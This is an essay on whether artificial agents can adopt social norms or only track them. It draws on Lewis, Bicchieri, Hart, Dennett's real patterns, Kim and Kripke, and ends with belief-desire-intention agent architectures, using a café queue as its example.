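# Can artificial agents adopt social norms, or only track them?

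## What it is to follow a social norm

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and breaking it tends to bring disapproval. Norms govern how loudly people talk in company, how near they stand to one another and who gets served next at a shop counter. Few are written into law. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied how people learn such rules and hold one another to them. Now that machines move and speak among people, there is also the question of whether an artificial agent can adopt a social norm as a person does, or can only detect the pattern and conform to it.

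Three machines are standing among the customers in a queue at a coffee counter. The planner is a delivery robot that computes a short, clear path to the till. Because tables and people block the floor on both sides, that path happens to put it at the end of the line. The tracker has learned from many mornings that people queue here, and it queues too. The adopter has also learned this, and it treats pushing in as wrong.

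An onlooker who watched for five minutes could not tell them apart. All three show conformity, which means behaviour that matches a norm, for whatever reason. Move the tables, though, and the planner rolls straight to the till. Or change the custom: suppose the café starts handing out numbered tickets, and customers sit down until the barista calls their number. The tracker takes a ticket and leaves the line. It has norm sensitivity, since it detects a normative regularity and adjusts its behaviour when the regularity or its context changes. (A normative regularity is a pattern of shared conduct that social pressure helps to keep up, whatever goes on in the minds of those who show it.)

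The adopter would also take a ticket, so telling it apart from the tracker takes a different test. Suppose the barista has turned away and the customers are looking at their phones, so that pushing in would save ten minutes and have no consequences. A tracker that stood in line only to avoid complaints now has no reason to stay. A tracker that copies the majority will stay, but it will treat a customer who slips in ahead of it only as more data on how often people queue. The adopter will also stay, but it will count the customer's move as a breach and may speak up. Norm adoption means taking a norm as one's own standard, so that it guides one's conduct and judgment of others even when conforming brings no benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) likewise describes adoption among people as acquiring both a guide to behaviour and a standard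 for evaluating it.

Speaking up is a sanction, meaning a response that rewards keeping a norm or penalises breaking it. Other sanctions include frowns, gossip, fines, ostracism and violence. Psychologists still dispute which mental mechanisms produce these responses.

### Conventions

The simplest shared patterns need no sanctions. The standard account of them, David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), began with a puzzle about language. Words could have meant other things, so their meanings seem to rest on convention. Yet the first speakers cannot have met to agree on them, because they would have needed a language to do so. Lewis set out to explain how a convention can exist when nobody agreed to it, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

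Lewis starts from what he calls coordination problems. When a telephone call drops, both speakers want one of them to ring back while the other waits. Two people rowing a boat want to pull at the same rate, whatever the rate is. Drivers on a winding two-lane road care little which side they use, provided the others use it too. *Convention for One* (2026), which still treats Lewis's account as the received view, reduces the driving case to a game in which each player gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

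| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cells in which each driver gets 1 are equilibria, because neither driver could do better by changing sides alone. Both are equally good for the drivers. But suppose that most drivers, by historical accident, keep right. A newcomer who expects this has a reason to keep right. Doing so gives the next newcomer grounds for the same expectation, so the pattern sustains itself without any agreement or enforcement.

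The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition, which has five clauses. A regularity in some recurring situation is a convention in a population when (1) everyone conforms to it; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; (4) everyone prefers that all conform, provided that all but one already do; and (5) there is some incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred all to follow, had all but one been following it. The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions. All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later allowed for a few exceptions.

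If the tracker preferred to avoid collisions and could predict well what other drivers will do, it would have most of what keeps a driving convention going. Common knowledge seems a more demanding requirement, but critics have disputed it even for humans. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak by convention, because the arbitrariness lies in how the practice came about. If Burge is right, someone can be party to a convention while understanding rather little about it.

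A second criticism, made by Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor, bears more closely on norms. They object that Lewis leaves out the "ought". People who share a convention about how far apart to stand in conversation think that one *should* stand that far apart, but the five clauses don't include this belief. Lewis had anticipated the objection. He replied that once a convention prevails, anyone who breaks it acts against his own preferences and everyone else's, and others will notice and reproach or distrust him for it. Conventions therefore tend to become norms. Gilbert answered that this tendency doesn't make being a norm essential to a convention, because rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever regarding it as a norm or enforcing it.

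Gilbert seems to be right on that narrow point, and *Convention for One* gives everyday examples. Kate often wakes in the night and takes her morning pill then. She tips the bottle over to tell her later self that she has taken it. The opposite signal would have worked as well, so this is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem between the earlier Kate and the later one. If she changed the signal tomorrow, she might confuse herself, but she would wrong nobody. The paper calls such cases conventions, while Gilbert would not. Whether or not they count as conventions, they show that coordination can work well without any "ought".

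Which side of the till the line forms on is a convention in Lewis's sense, but waiting one's turn is not. It fails his fourth clause, because a customer in a hurry would rather not wait even when everyone else does.

### Bicchieri's conditions

Situations of this sort, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint, are what game theorists call mixed-motive games. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, argues that social norms exist to deal with them. Her main illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Moved to the café, with her numbers, it looks like this:

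| | Other customer waits | Other customer pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You push in | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You do better by pushing in whatever the other customer does. If they wait their turn, you get 4 instead of 3, and if they push in, you get 1 instead of 0. The other customer can reason the same way, and then you end up in a scuffle and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by waiting your turn.

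Bicchieri's definition says what has to be true of people for a norm to change this. A rule is a social norm in a population when enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it in such situations, on condition that they believe enough other people follow it, and also believe that enough other people expect them to follow it. For some members this second belief must include the thought that the others want them to conform and may sanction them.

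Bicchieri calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation and the belief about what others expect of oneself a normative expectation. She uses "expect" here chiefly in the sense of obligation, not just prediction. Bicchieri and Sontuoso later write more plainly, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, that the preference to conform depends on believing both that people will follow the behaviour and that they think it ought to be followed.

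When those beliefs are in place, the game changes for the norm follower. A narrowly selfish player ranks pushing in while the other waits first, then both waiting, then both pushing in, then waiting while the other pushes in. A norm follower ranks both waiting first, then both pushing in, then pushing in while the other waits, and waiting while the other pushes in is still last. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, like the one the drivers face, except that everybody prefers the equilibrium in which both wait.

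The norm follower may still push in. Bicchieri only ranks the outcomes, so the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 used here are illustrative. If *q* is the chance that the other customer will wait, waiting is worth 3*q* on average and pushing in is worth *q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − *q*, so she does better by waiting when *q* is above one half. In the original game, pushing in was better whatever the value of *q*. A norm follower who sees a few people push in lowers her estimate of *q* and, past some point, pushes in too, so a norm can collapse even among people who would all have preferred to keep it.

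The definition also distinguishes social norms from shared habits, descriptive norms and conventions. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect others to, but their choice doesn't depend on that expectation. Anyone who felt cold would still wear a coat if everyone else stopped, so this is a shared habit. People who follow a fashion want to do what others do and would stop if others stopped. Bicchieri calls fashions descriptive norms. They require empirical expectations but no belief that anyone is under an obligation. Conventions such as the rule of the road resemble descriptive norms in this respect. Both solve coordination games, and following them does not go against self-interest. Drivers do say that one "ought" to keep right, but this "ought" is prudential, since it is dangerous not to. Following a social norm requires people to give something up, and they need the further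 belief about obligation to motivate them to do it.

Because norms depend so much on beliefs, behaviour can be a poor guide to which norms exist. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them in debt by offering help, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have found few and concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, when that norm was shaping much of what they did. A machine that learned norms only from how often people behave in a given way would make the same mistake.

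People's private opinion of a norm is an equally poor guide to whether they follow it. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but believe that others think they should. Each complies, and each may assume that the others comply out of conviction. So a person can follow a social norm, in Bicchieri's sense, while wishing it didn't exist. She says people may comply because they fear negative sanctions, want to please others, or accept others' expectations as reasonable. Those who comply for the last reason also accept that others may rightly reproach them if they fail to.

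A person who queues solely for fear of complaints can meet all of Bicchieri's conditions for following a norm without adopting it as their own standard. They come close to adopting it only if they accept the expectations as reasonable. Even then, their preference for following it remains conditional, so adopting the norm of queueing doesn't require them to queue when no one else does. Bicchieri reserves unconditional commitment for moral norms, such as the one against killing, which people have reason to follow whatever others do.

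Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction and allows that most norm-following is automatic, so people in queues need not be calculating. On her view, beliefs and preferences can be dispositions that become apparent only when something disturbs them. To find out whether a man's honesty is conditional, one asks what he would do if everyone lied. This test does not depend on what the agent is made of. In her one remark about machines, Bicchieri writes that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent the seller who should have warned of the fault. Resentment is appropriate when someone has flouted an expectation that others were entitled to have. She was writing about the computers of 2006, and her remark leaves open whether any machine could be a proper target of resentment.

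### The observer and the participant

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had drawn a related distinction between rules and shared habits, based on people's attitudes. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, he compares going to the cinema on Saturday nights with the rule that men bare their heads in church. Both are regularities, but nobody criticises a neighbour for skipping the cinema, while people do criticise a man who keeps his hat on in church. The group regards his lapse as a good reason for the criticism, and normally so does he. A rule also requires at least some members to see the behaviour as a standard for everybody, whereas a habit can be general without anyone noticing. Hart gives the example of chess players, who move the queen in similar ways but also have views about how anyone ought to move it, and take what he calls a "reflective critical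 attitude" to the pattern.

In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines an outside observer who lacks this attitude and records what the members of a group do and what happens to those who deviate. In time the observer can predict hostile reactions fairly well, and can even live among the group without getting into trouble. Hart compares this with watching a traffic signal and concluding that when the light turns red the traffic will probably stop. The conclusion is true, but it leaves out that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. They also think that a driver who runs it has given them cause for complaint, while the observer takes the violation only as a sign that complaints will follow. Hart calls the drivers' point of view internal and the observer's external.

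Hart's external point of view roughly describes the tracker, but it covers several different positions. *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro 2006) distinguishes three. The behaviourist only records regularities. The scholar reports that the group accepts a rule without accepting it himself, which is Hart's own position as a theorist. The "bad man", described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, obeys the law only to escape the penalty. A machine that predicts sanctions and avoids them has the same information as the behaviourist and uses it as the bad man would. A machine that can correctly explain that the British think queue-jumping rude is closer to the scholar. It knows more about the norm than the behaviourist does, but it may still not accept the norm.

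On Shapiro's reading of Hart, someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises those who do not, lets others criticise in the same way, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" to express the criticism. She need not think the rule morally right. She may accept it out of deference to tradition or long-term self-interest, and a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. Hart also denied that feelings of compulsion are necessary, so his account gives little support to the argument that machines cannot adopt norms because they feel nothing.

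A robot that announces "you ought not to push in" may not have accepted any norm. Hart says that the critical attitude displays itself in criticism and demands, but these can occur without the attitude. If acceptance simply is the standing disposition to conform and criticise, as some of his wording suggests, then a machine with a stable enough disposition would qualify. If the disposition is only evidence of some further commitment, a machine might have the disposition without the commitment. Much of the disagreement about artificial agents depends on which of these accounts of acceptance one adopts.

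### What machines can do and what they should do

Even if engineers could build a café robot that adopts norms, the owner might prefer one that only tracks them, since customers may not want a robot to correct their manners. A more serious concern is that, as Bicchieri points out, many norms do no good and are hard to remove once established. A machine that adopted the veil norm in her example would add to pressure that most of the women it met wanted to end, and it would mistake their silence for agreement.

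Trackers can undermine a norm if there are too many of them, a risk Hart noticed in the human case. He argued that in a society with no courts or police, people who keep the rules only from fear of social pressure must remain a minority, because otherwise there would be too little pressure to fear. Similarly, a tracker that queues at a counter only to avoid complaints can do so indefinitely among people who complain. If everyone there were such a tracker, nobody would complain, and none of them would have a reason to wait.

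The question of whether a machine can adopt a norm is separate from whether anyone should build it to do so. The first depends on what adoption is and how the machine behaves when tested, and the second on the norm, who has to live with the result, and how many other machines are involved. Even if a machine can adopt norms, it might be better for it to only track some of them and leave enforcement to people. Adoption might also be desirable in cases where nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

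## Real patterns, and how a norm could be one

To track the queueing norm at a coffee counter, a robot has to detect it, but its camera registers only bodies, tables and a till. Customers can follow the same norm in a straight line, in a line that winds round the tables, or sitting down with numbered tickets, so the norm is not any single arrangement of bodies. This could suggest that the robot has nothing to detect except people moving about.

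Philosophers have argued about beliefs in much the same way. Many held that beliefs must either be as real as viruses or not exist at all. In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) looked for a position in between. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find too useful to give up. The usefulness matters because anyone can define an abstract point. Dennett's "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he ever lost. It has as good a claim to exist as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. Dennett took beliefs seriously because they are patterns that let us predict what people will do, and one could take norms seriously for the same reason.

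### Dennett's criterion

To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced every frame. In each row it alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and it added random noise, more in some frames than in others. The bars are nearly perfect in the cleanest frame and show through heavy speckle in others. In the last, the noise hides them so completely that nobody could tell the frame from randomly scattered dots.

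Dennett decided whether the bars are really there by counting bits. One bit records whether a dot is black or white, so sending any frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be sent in a shorter message that gives a rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) and lists the few dots that break it. Noisier frames need longer lists, and for the swamped frame the message is no shorter than sending every dot. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself can reproduce it. Dennett adapted this into a criterion for patterns, by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if nobody has found that description.

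Calling the last frame "F" and sending only that letter would be cheating, because sender and receiver would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ such frames, so the longest names would take 900 bits.

Real patterns also support prediction. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each bet. Both get rich, so Brown can't dismiss Jones's pattern as an illusion. If it were one, Jones would have lost his money. Astrologers see patterns too, but according to Dennett nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

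### The Game of Life

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, and every other cell will be off. These rules determine everything that happens, so anyone with enough patience can predict it perfectly, cell by cell.

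People who watch the Game of Life soon stop talking about individual cells and start talking about shapes. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears after four ticks one step to the southeast. The cells themselves don't move, and the glider is soon made up of entirely different cells, but it is hard to describe the screen without saying that something is travelling across it. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what a large configuration will do without computing every cell, though they will occasionally be wrong when stray debris hits a glider and breaks it.

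In principle, one can build a whole computer out of such parts. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing one would need about 10¹³ cells. It could run a chess program, and someone who knew it was playing chess could predict the next state of trillions of cells, fairly reliably, by working out White's best move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, treating something as an agent that acts on beliefs and goals. People do this to each other constantly. It's easy to predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to try to predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

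The pattern in the man's behaviour may not need a matching rule inside him. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if the brain contained structures that corresponded to them. Dennett disagreed, and made a second set of frames to show why. He scattered dots around five centres, with no edges anywhere, then repeatedly changed the dots in a small window to the colour of the majority. Sharp-edged bars gradually appeared, much like the earlier ones, although nobody had specified the edges. Dennett thought that a rule of thought can similarly shape behaviour without being represented in the head, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. A queue could also form out of many small adjustments, without any customer thinking of the rule.

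### Ladyman and Ross

Dennett used the idea of real patterns to defend beliefs. James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), used it to say what exists according to science as a whole, and they wanted a stricter criterion. Their definition, quoted in McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), has two conditions. First, a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. Second, it must have a model that carries information about at least one pattern in a form with less "logical depth" than the bit-by-bit record, and no physically possible device may be able to project that pattern from another real pattern of still lower logical depth. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computing needed to unpack data from a short description.

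This last requirement is meant to exclude redundant patterns. "Customers queue on Tuesdays" supports good predictions and shortens the Tuesday records, but anyone who already knows that customers queue learns nothing from it. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, agree with the aim but show that the definition does not achieve it. They rebuild the definition using conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce one string of symbols when given another. On their account, too, a pattern is not real if ignoring it loses no information about the data.

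Ladyman and Ross conclude that the special sciences, meaning every science except fundamental physics, describe things that are real in their own right. Ladyman's slogan in *Patterns All The Way Up* is "to be is to be a real pattern". His example is a gas. A full description of its particles needs about 10²³ quantities, but the gas laws predict its behaviour quite well with three, whether the gas is hydrogen, helium or air. Pressure is an average over a short time, so it is not identical with any arrangement of particles at an instant. It can also push a piston, which a set of instantaneous arrangements cannot do. So a physicist can measure and explain pressure without first defining it particle by particle.

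Physics still has priority over the other sciences in one respect. If a hypothesis in biology or economics conflicts with fundamental physics, scientists should reject it for that reason alone, and the rule doesn't apply in reverse. But being compatible with physics is a much weaker requirement than being reducible to it. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on the book, Ladyman and Ross replied to critics that they don't expect fundamental physics ever to explain the specific nature of chairs.

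Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, also accepts real patterns but is less relaxed about reduction. He points out that physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the behaviour of atoms, so the two descriptions are not independent. He still denies that a fluid is its atoms added together, since a fluid is continuous and the atoms are scattered points. He calls it a pattern in their behaviour, real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. Nobody has derived a norm from the behaviour of atoms or is about to, but on either view one can study the pattern before anyone has the derivation.

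Wallace's and Ladyman's papers are chapters of *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), edited by Tyler Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Ross, the first book devoted to the topic. In a University of Arizona interview, also titled *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse says the book grew out of a 2022 conference and that Dennett had meant to answer each chapter but died before he could. The contributors apply the idea to physics, biology, economics, linguistics and cognitive science. Ladyman comes close to discussing norms when he counts the strategies and equilibria of evolutionary game theory as real patterns, which exist only once there is a population whose choices and preferences roughly fit the game. The equilibrium in which Bicchieri's norm followers all wait is one such pattern. Ross went on to model norms with game theory.

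### A queue in bits

Suppose that in one week, 1,000 customers arrive at a counter where other people are already waiting. Of these, 960 join the queue and 40 push in, and 44 of the 1,000 hear a complaint.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the queue | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Pushed in | 34 | 6 | 40 |

Listing the choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. It is cheaper to state the rule and then the exceptions. Giving each exception its number in the series, as Dennett does with his dots, takes about 10 bits apiece, or 400 bits for all 40. An efficient code does better still. If a fraction *p* of the cases are exceptions, it needs on average about *H*(*p*) bits per case, where

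*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This quantity, the entropy, is 1 when exceptions are as common as the rule and falls to 0 as they disappear. For *p* = 0.04 it comes to 0.186 + 0.057, or about 0.242, so the 1,000 choices take about 242 bits. The message must also state the rule. "Customers join the end of the line" has 34 characters, which at 8 bits each adds 272 bits. The total is then about 514 bits, still only a little over half of the full list. (By the same formula, a frame like Dennett's with a quarter of its dots flipped would take about 730 bits instead of 900, plus the cost of describing the bars.)

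Queueing at this counter is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, but so is any equally common habit. If 960 customers paid by card and 40 in cash, the saving would be the same, and nobody thinks paying in cash breaks a norm.

The complaints make the difference. Coded without regard to who pushed in, they take 1,000 × *H*(0.044), or about 260 bits. Now suppose that the receiver already knows who pushed in. The sender can then use one code for those 40 customers, most of whom heard a complaint, and another for the 960, hardly any of whom did:

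40 × *H*(34/40) + 960 × *H*(10/960) ≈ 24.4 + 80.2 ≈ 105 bits.

Knowing about the breaches saves about 156 bits. This is an estimate of mutual information, which Suñé and Martínez define as the amount by which the description of one thing shrinks once you have the other. By contrast, if 2 of the 40 cash payers and 42 of the 960 card payers heard a complaint, knowing how each customer paid would save less than a tenth of a bit.

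A norm takes longer to detect than a habit, because breaches are rare. "Those who push in draw complaints" takes 264 bits to state in the same way, but saves only 156 bits in a week. After a second week like the first, it would have saved 312 bits, more than it takes to state. A robot new to the café could thus be confident about the queuing well before it had good evidence that people hold one another to it.

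The saving on complaints is a good but fallible sign of a norm. Customers also groan when the card machine fails, which breaks no norm. Drivers hoot at anyone on the wrong side of the road, so complaints don't separate a social norm from a convention that people enforce. And if nobody dared to push in, there would be no breaches to complain about and no saving, however strict the norm was. An observer would then need other evidence. Ladyman considers this normal in science, where researchers accept that something exists once it turns up in several independent kinds of measurement. He sees a defect in the Game of Life as a model, because gliders turn up in only one kind of data. Evidence of a queueing norm could also come from the apologies of people who push in by mistake, the excuses of those who do it on purpose, and the answers customers give when asked.

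### Tracking a norm without defining it

These ideas support an argument that a machine can be sensitive to a norm even if nobody can define the norm in physical terms. When a group has a norm, there is usually a real pattern in what its members do and how they respond to breaches. An agent that can detect this pattern and adjust to it is sensitive to the norm. It can detect the pattern without defining it in terms of its underlying parts, just as Robert Boyle found the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume long before anyone could show that gases consist of molecules.

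A designer who defined queueing at a café by where people stand would have to start again when the café introduced numbered tickets. A better pattern is that the barista serves people in the order they arrived, which holds for a line, for tickets, and for shops where each newcomer asks who is last. A robot that had learned this pattern could make sense of the tickets on the first day, while one that had only learned to stand behind the nearest person could not. But a robot might not find the better pattern. Dennett says that observers need luck or cleverness to find the right perspective, and a robot may have neither.

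Even if the argument works, it covers only the tracker, not the adopter.

### Patterns and observers

Dennett links patterns to observers. He says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that creatures with other senses or interests would notice different ones. He also thought that two people could attribute different beliefs to the same woman, predict her equally well over the years, and still disagree about crucial cases, each treating his own failed predictions as noise. In his view, there need be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs.

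The same could happen with a norm. Suppose the barista often serves regulars first. One observer concludes that the norm is to wait one's turn and treats the exceptions for regulars as noise. Another concludes that the norm is for regulars to go first and everyone else to wait. If both observers predict equally well, it is unclear what could make one of them right about the café's norm.

McAllister raises a more radical doubt, concluding that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He notes that any data set is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder that you call noise. Oceanographers find several patterns in sea levels and a cause for each: a bulge of some twenty kilometres at the equator, hills and valleys of about a hundred metres, and local differences of centimetres. "Every second customer pushes in" is likewise a pattern in the café's records, with about half the cases as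 noise. McAllister argues that neither prediction nor compression can separate real patterns from bogus ones, because both depend on how much noise accompanies the pattern. One could keep the cause of a genuine pattern fixed and change the other causes until a bogus pattern compressed the data better.

Other philosophers have tried to limit which patterns count as real. Millhouse proposes, according to a summary on the website Geometry Matters, that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it needs. Franklin and Robertson require a higher-level thing to bring something new and to "screen off" the details beneath it, so that someone who knows the higher-level facts predicts no better by learning the details. They argue that these requirements exclude artificial kinds such as the "trout-turkey".

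A tracker doesn't need this dispute to be settled. Our interests affect which patterns we look for, but they don't make a prediction correct. A robot that expected every second customer to push in would do no better than one that tossed a coin, while a robot that expected people to queue would be right 96 times in 100. McAllister could answer that this shows only which pattern is useful, but norm sensitivity requires only a useful pattern, and the queue is real too if every pattern is.

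The case of the regulars is harder, but customers, unlike sea water, are observers themselves. They act on the pattern they see when they decide whether to complain, whereas the water behaves the same whichever pattern the oceanographer picks out. If customers let regulars go ahead but object when anyone else does, the second observer has the better account. We can also ask the customers, though sometimes they will disagree with each other. The café may then have no settled norm about regulars, and a good tracker should be unsure.

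### Kim's exclusion argument

A customer pushes in, and the woman behind her says, "Excuse me, there's a queue." It seems natural to say that she spoke up because of the norm. But what she produced was sound, her muscles produced it, and signals from her brain moved the muscles. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued, about the mind, that such physical causes leave no work for any others. Ladyman (2008), in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics*, sets out the argument as five propositions that cannot all be true. With norms in place of mental states, they are:

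1. Effects do not generally have two competing causes, each sufficient by itself.
2. Norms are not reducible to physical states.
3. Physical states realise norms, and norms cannot differ unless something physical differs.
4. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, or at least one that fixes its chance.
5. Norms can cause things, such as complaints.

Kim's own solution was to give up irreducibility. He held that mental states cause things because they are nothing over and above physical states. Someone who said the same of norms would have to give the physical definition that the tracking argument was meant to make unnecessary.

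Critics have replied that one could use the same reasoning against every cause in geology or biology, yet few people would accept that earthquakes never knock down houses. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds a similar tension between the completeness of physics and the claim that other sciences are irreducible to it. Kim tried to limit the argument's reach by saying that a baseball has powers that its particles lack, such as the power to break a window. Ladyman objects that this contradicts Kim's own premise that physical causes at the lowest level are sufficient, since the ball would be moving particles of glass.

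Two other replies offer more support for norms. The philosopher Ned Block and others see little problem with an event having causes at several levels. Ladyman observes that geologists would object to two rival geological causes that were each sufficient for the same event, but it's far from obvious that they would object to underlying physical causes.

The other reply depends on what would have happened otherwise. A hot gas that expands and moves a piston would still have moved it if the gas particles had been in a slightly different state with the same temperature and pressure. The movement therefore depended on the pressure, not on the particles' exact state. The complaint in the café is similar. If the customer had stepped in from the left instead of the right, using different muscles and nerves, the woman behind her would still have complained. If she had taken the same steps to fetch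 a napkin, nobody would have minded. And in a café where people didn't queue, she could have walked straight to the till without anyone complaining. Dennett makes the point with a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and knowing who can read the sign helps to predict the crowd, whereas the colour of the lettering hardly matters.

Kim would answer that facts of this sort help us explain events but do not show that a norm produces anything. Ladyman thinks this notion of production comes from an outdated picture in which the world consists of little things that bump into each other. He adds that many philosophers of physics doubt that fundamental physics contains causes at all. The dispute remains open, but it matters little for tracking norms. The robot needs to predict whether people would complain if it pushed in, and Kim never denied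 that we can know such things. If Kim is right, we may have to revise our account of what a norm is, but the robot's predictions will be just as good.

### Doing and doing correctly

A record of what people do is not enough to establish what they ought to do. Saul Kripke turned this into a famous problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. If so, she should have answered 5. Her past answers fit both functions equally well.

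Saying that she was disposed to answer 125 doesn't help. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and if the right answer were whatever someone is disposed to give, every habitual mistake would be correct. Kripke's point is that a disposition bears only on what she *will* answer, not on what she *should* answer if she means addition by "plus".

The café's records have the same weakness. If nobody has yet observed the café on 29 February, they fit "wait your turn, except on 29 February" as well as they fit "wait your turn". A compression criterion recommends the shorter rule, and brevity is a reason to use it for prediction, but brevity cannot be what makes pushing in wrong. Length also depends on the language of the description, since a language could have a short word for "quus" and need a long phrase for "plus". Suñé and Martínez accept the view that this bias becomes negligible if one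 measures length on a simple enough computer. That may be enough to reject the exception for 29 February, but it still gives us only a prediction about what customers will do that day.

Dennett accepts much of this. He describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program the machine is really running has no answer.

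A defender of tracking can reply that an agent can have norm sensitivity without settling what makes an action correct. The defender can also point out that the record includes customers' complaints as well as their behavior, and that a tracker can learn from those complaints what the group treats as correct. If half the customers started pushing in and the rest kept objecting, a robot that only counted queuers would conclude that the norm was fading, while one that also followed the complaints could see that it was still in force. Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, uses such corrections. On his reading, we can say that someone follows a rule only because members of a community check her answers against their own and correct her when they differ. Those corrections are public, so a machine can observe them too.

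They do not remove the difficulty entirely. Six of the customers who pushed in heard no complaint. They may have got away with a breach, or the barista may have waved them forward, which everybody knew was allowed. The counts are the same either way. Asking the other customers would often settle which it was. For a social norm, there may be no further fact beyond their answers, because it is hard to see how everyone in a café could be wrong about what their own queueing norm requires, as they could be about a long sum. Each person can still be wrong about what the others think, as the women in Bicchieri's veil example may be.

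The tracker also differs from the people it observes in how it handles new cases. Suppose a customer returns to the counter because her drink was wrong, and the question of whether she has to queue again has never come up. There is no pattern of complaints to consult, so the customers will have to work it out among themselves. Someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view can argue that the customer shouldn't have to queue again because she has already waited once. The tracker can use that argument only to predict which side will win.

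## Norms programmed into agents and norms learned by them

The simplest way to make a robot queue is to program it to join the end of any line it meets, and to include nothing that could conflict with that instruction. Such a robot cannot push in, so it never has to decide whether to follow the norm. From the mid-1990s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to build agents that could make this decision. These agents would weigh an obligation against other considerations, and could knowingly break it when something else was more important.

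### Obligations as a separate component

Many of these agents are based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed it as an account of how people plan, and the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a design for software. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, desires about how the world should be, and intentions, the plans it has committed to. None of these represents what other people require of the agent. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations as a fourth component.

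Storing obligations separately from desires lets the two conflict harmlessly until the agent resolves the conflict. If obligations were stored among the desires, an agent could have one desire to go straight to the till and another not to. These would contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

The components hold if-then rules. Suppose that a robot has gone to buy coffee, is in a hurry and finds people waiting. Its rules might be these:

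- Belief: nobody can both join the end of the line and go straight to the till.
- Belief: if I join the end of the line, I will be late back.
- Intention: buy a coffee.
- Obligation: if people are waiting, join the end of the line.
- Obligation: if I will be late back, send a message.
- Desire: if I am in a hurry, go straight to the till.

The robot repeatedly looks for rules whose conditions hold, applies one from the highest-ranking component, and adds the conclusion to a list. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something already on the list.

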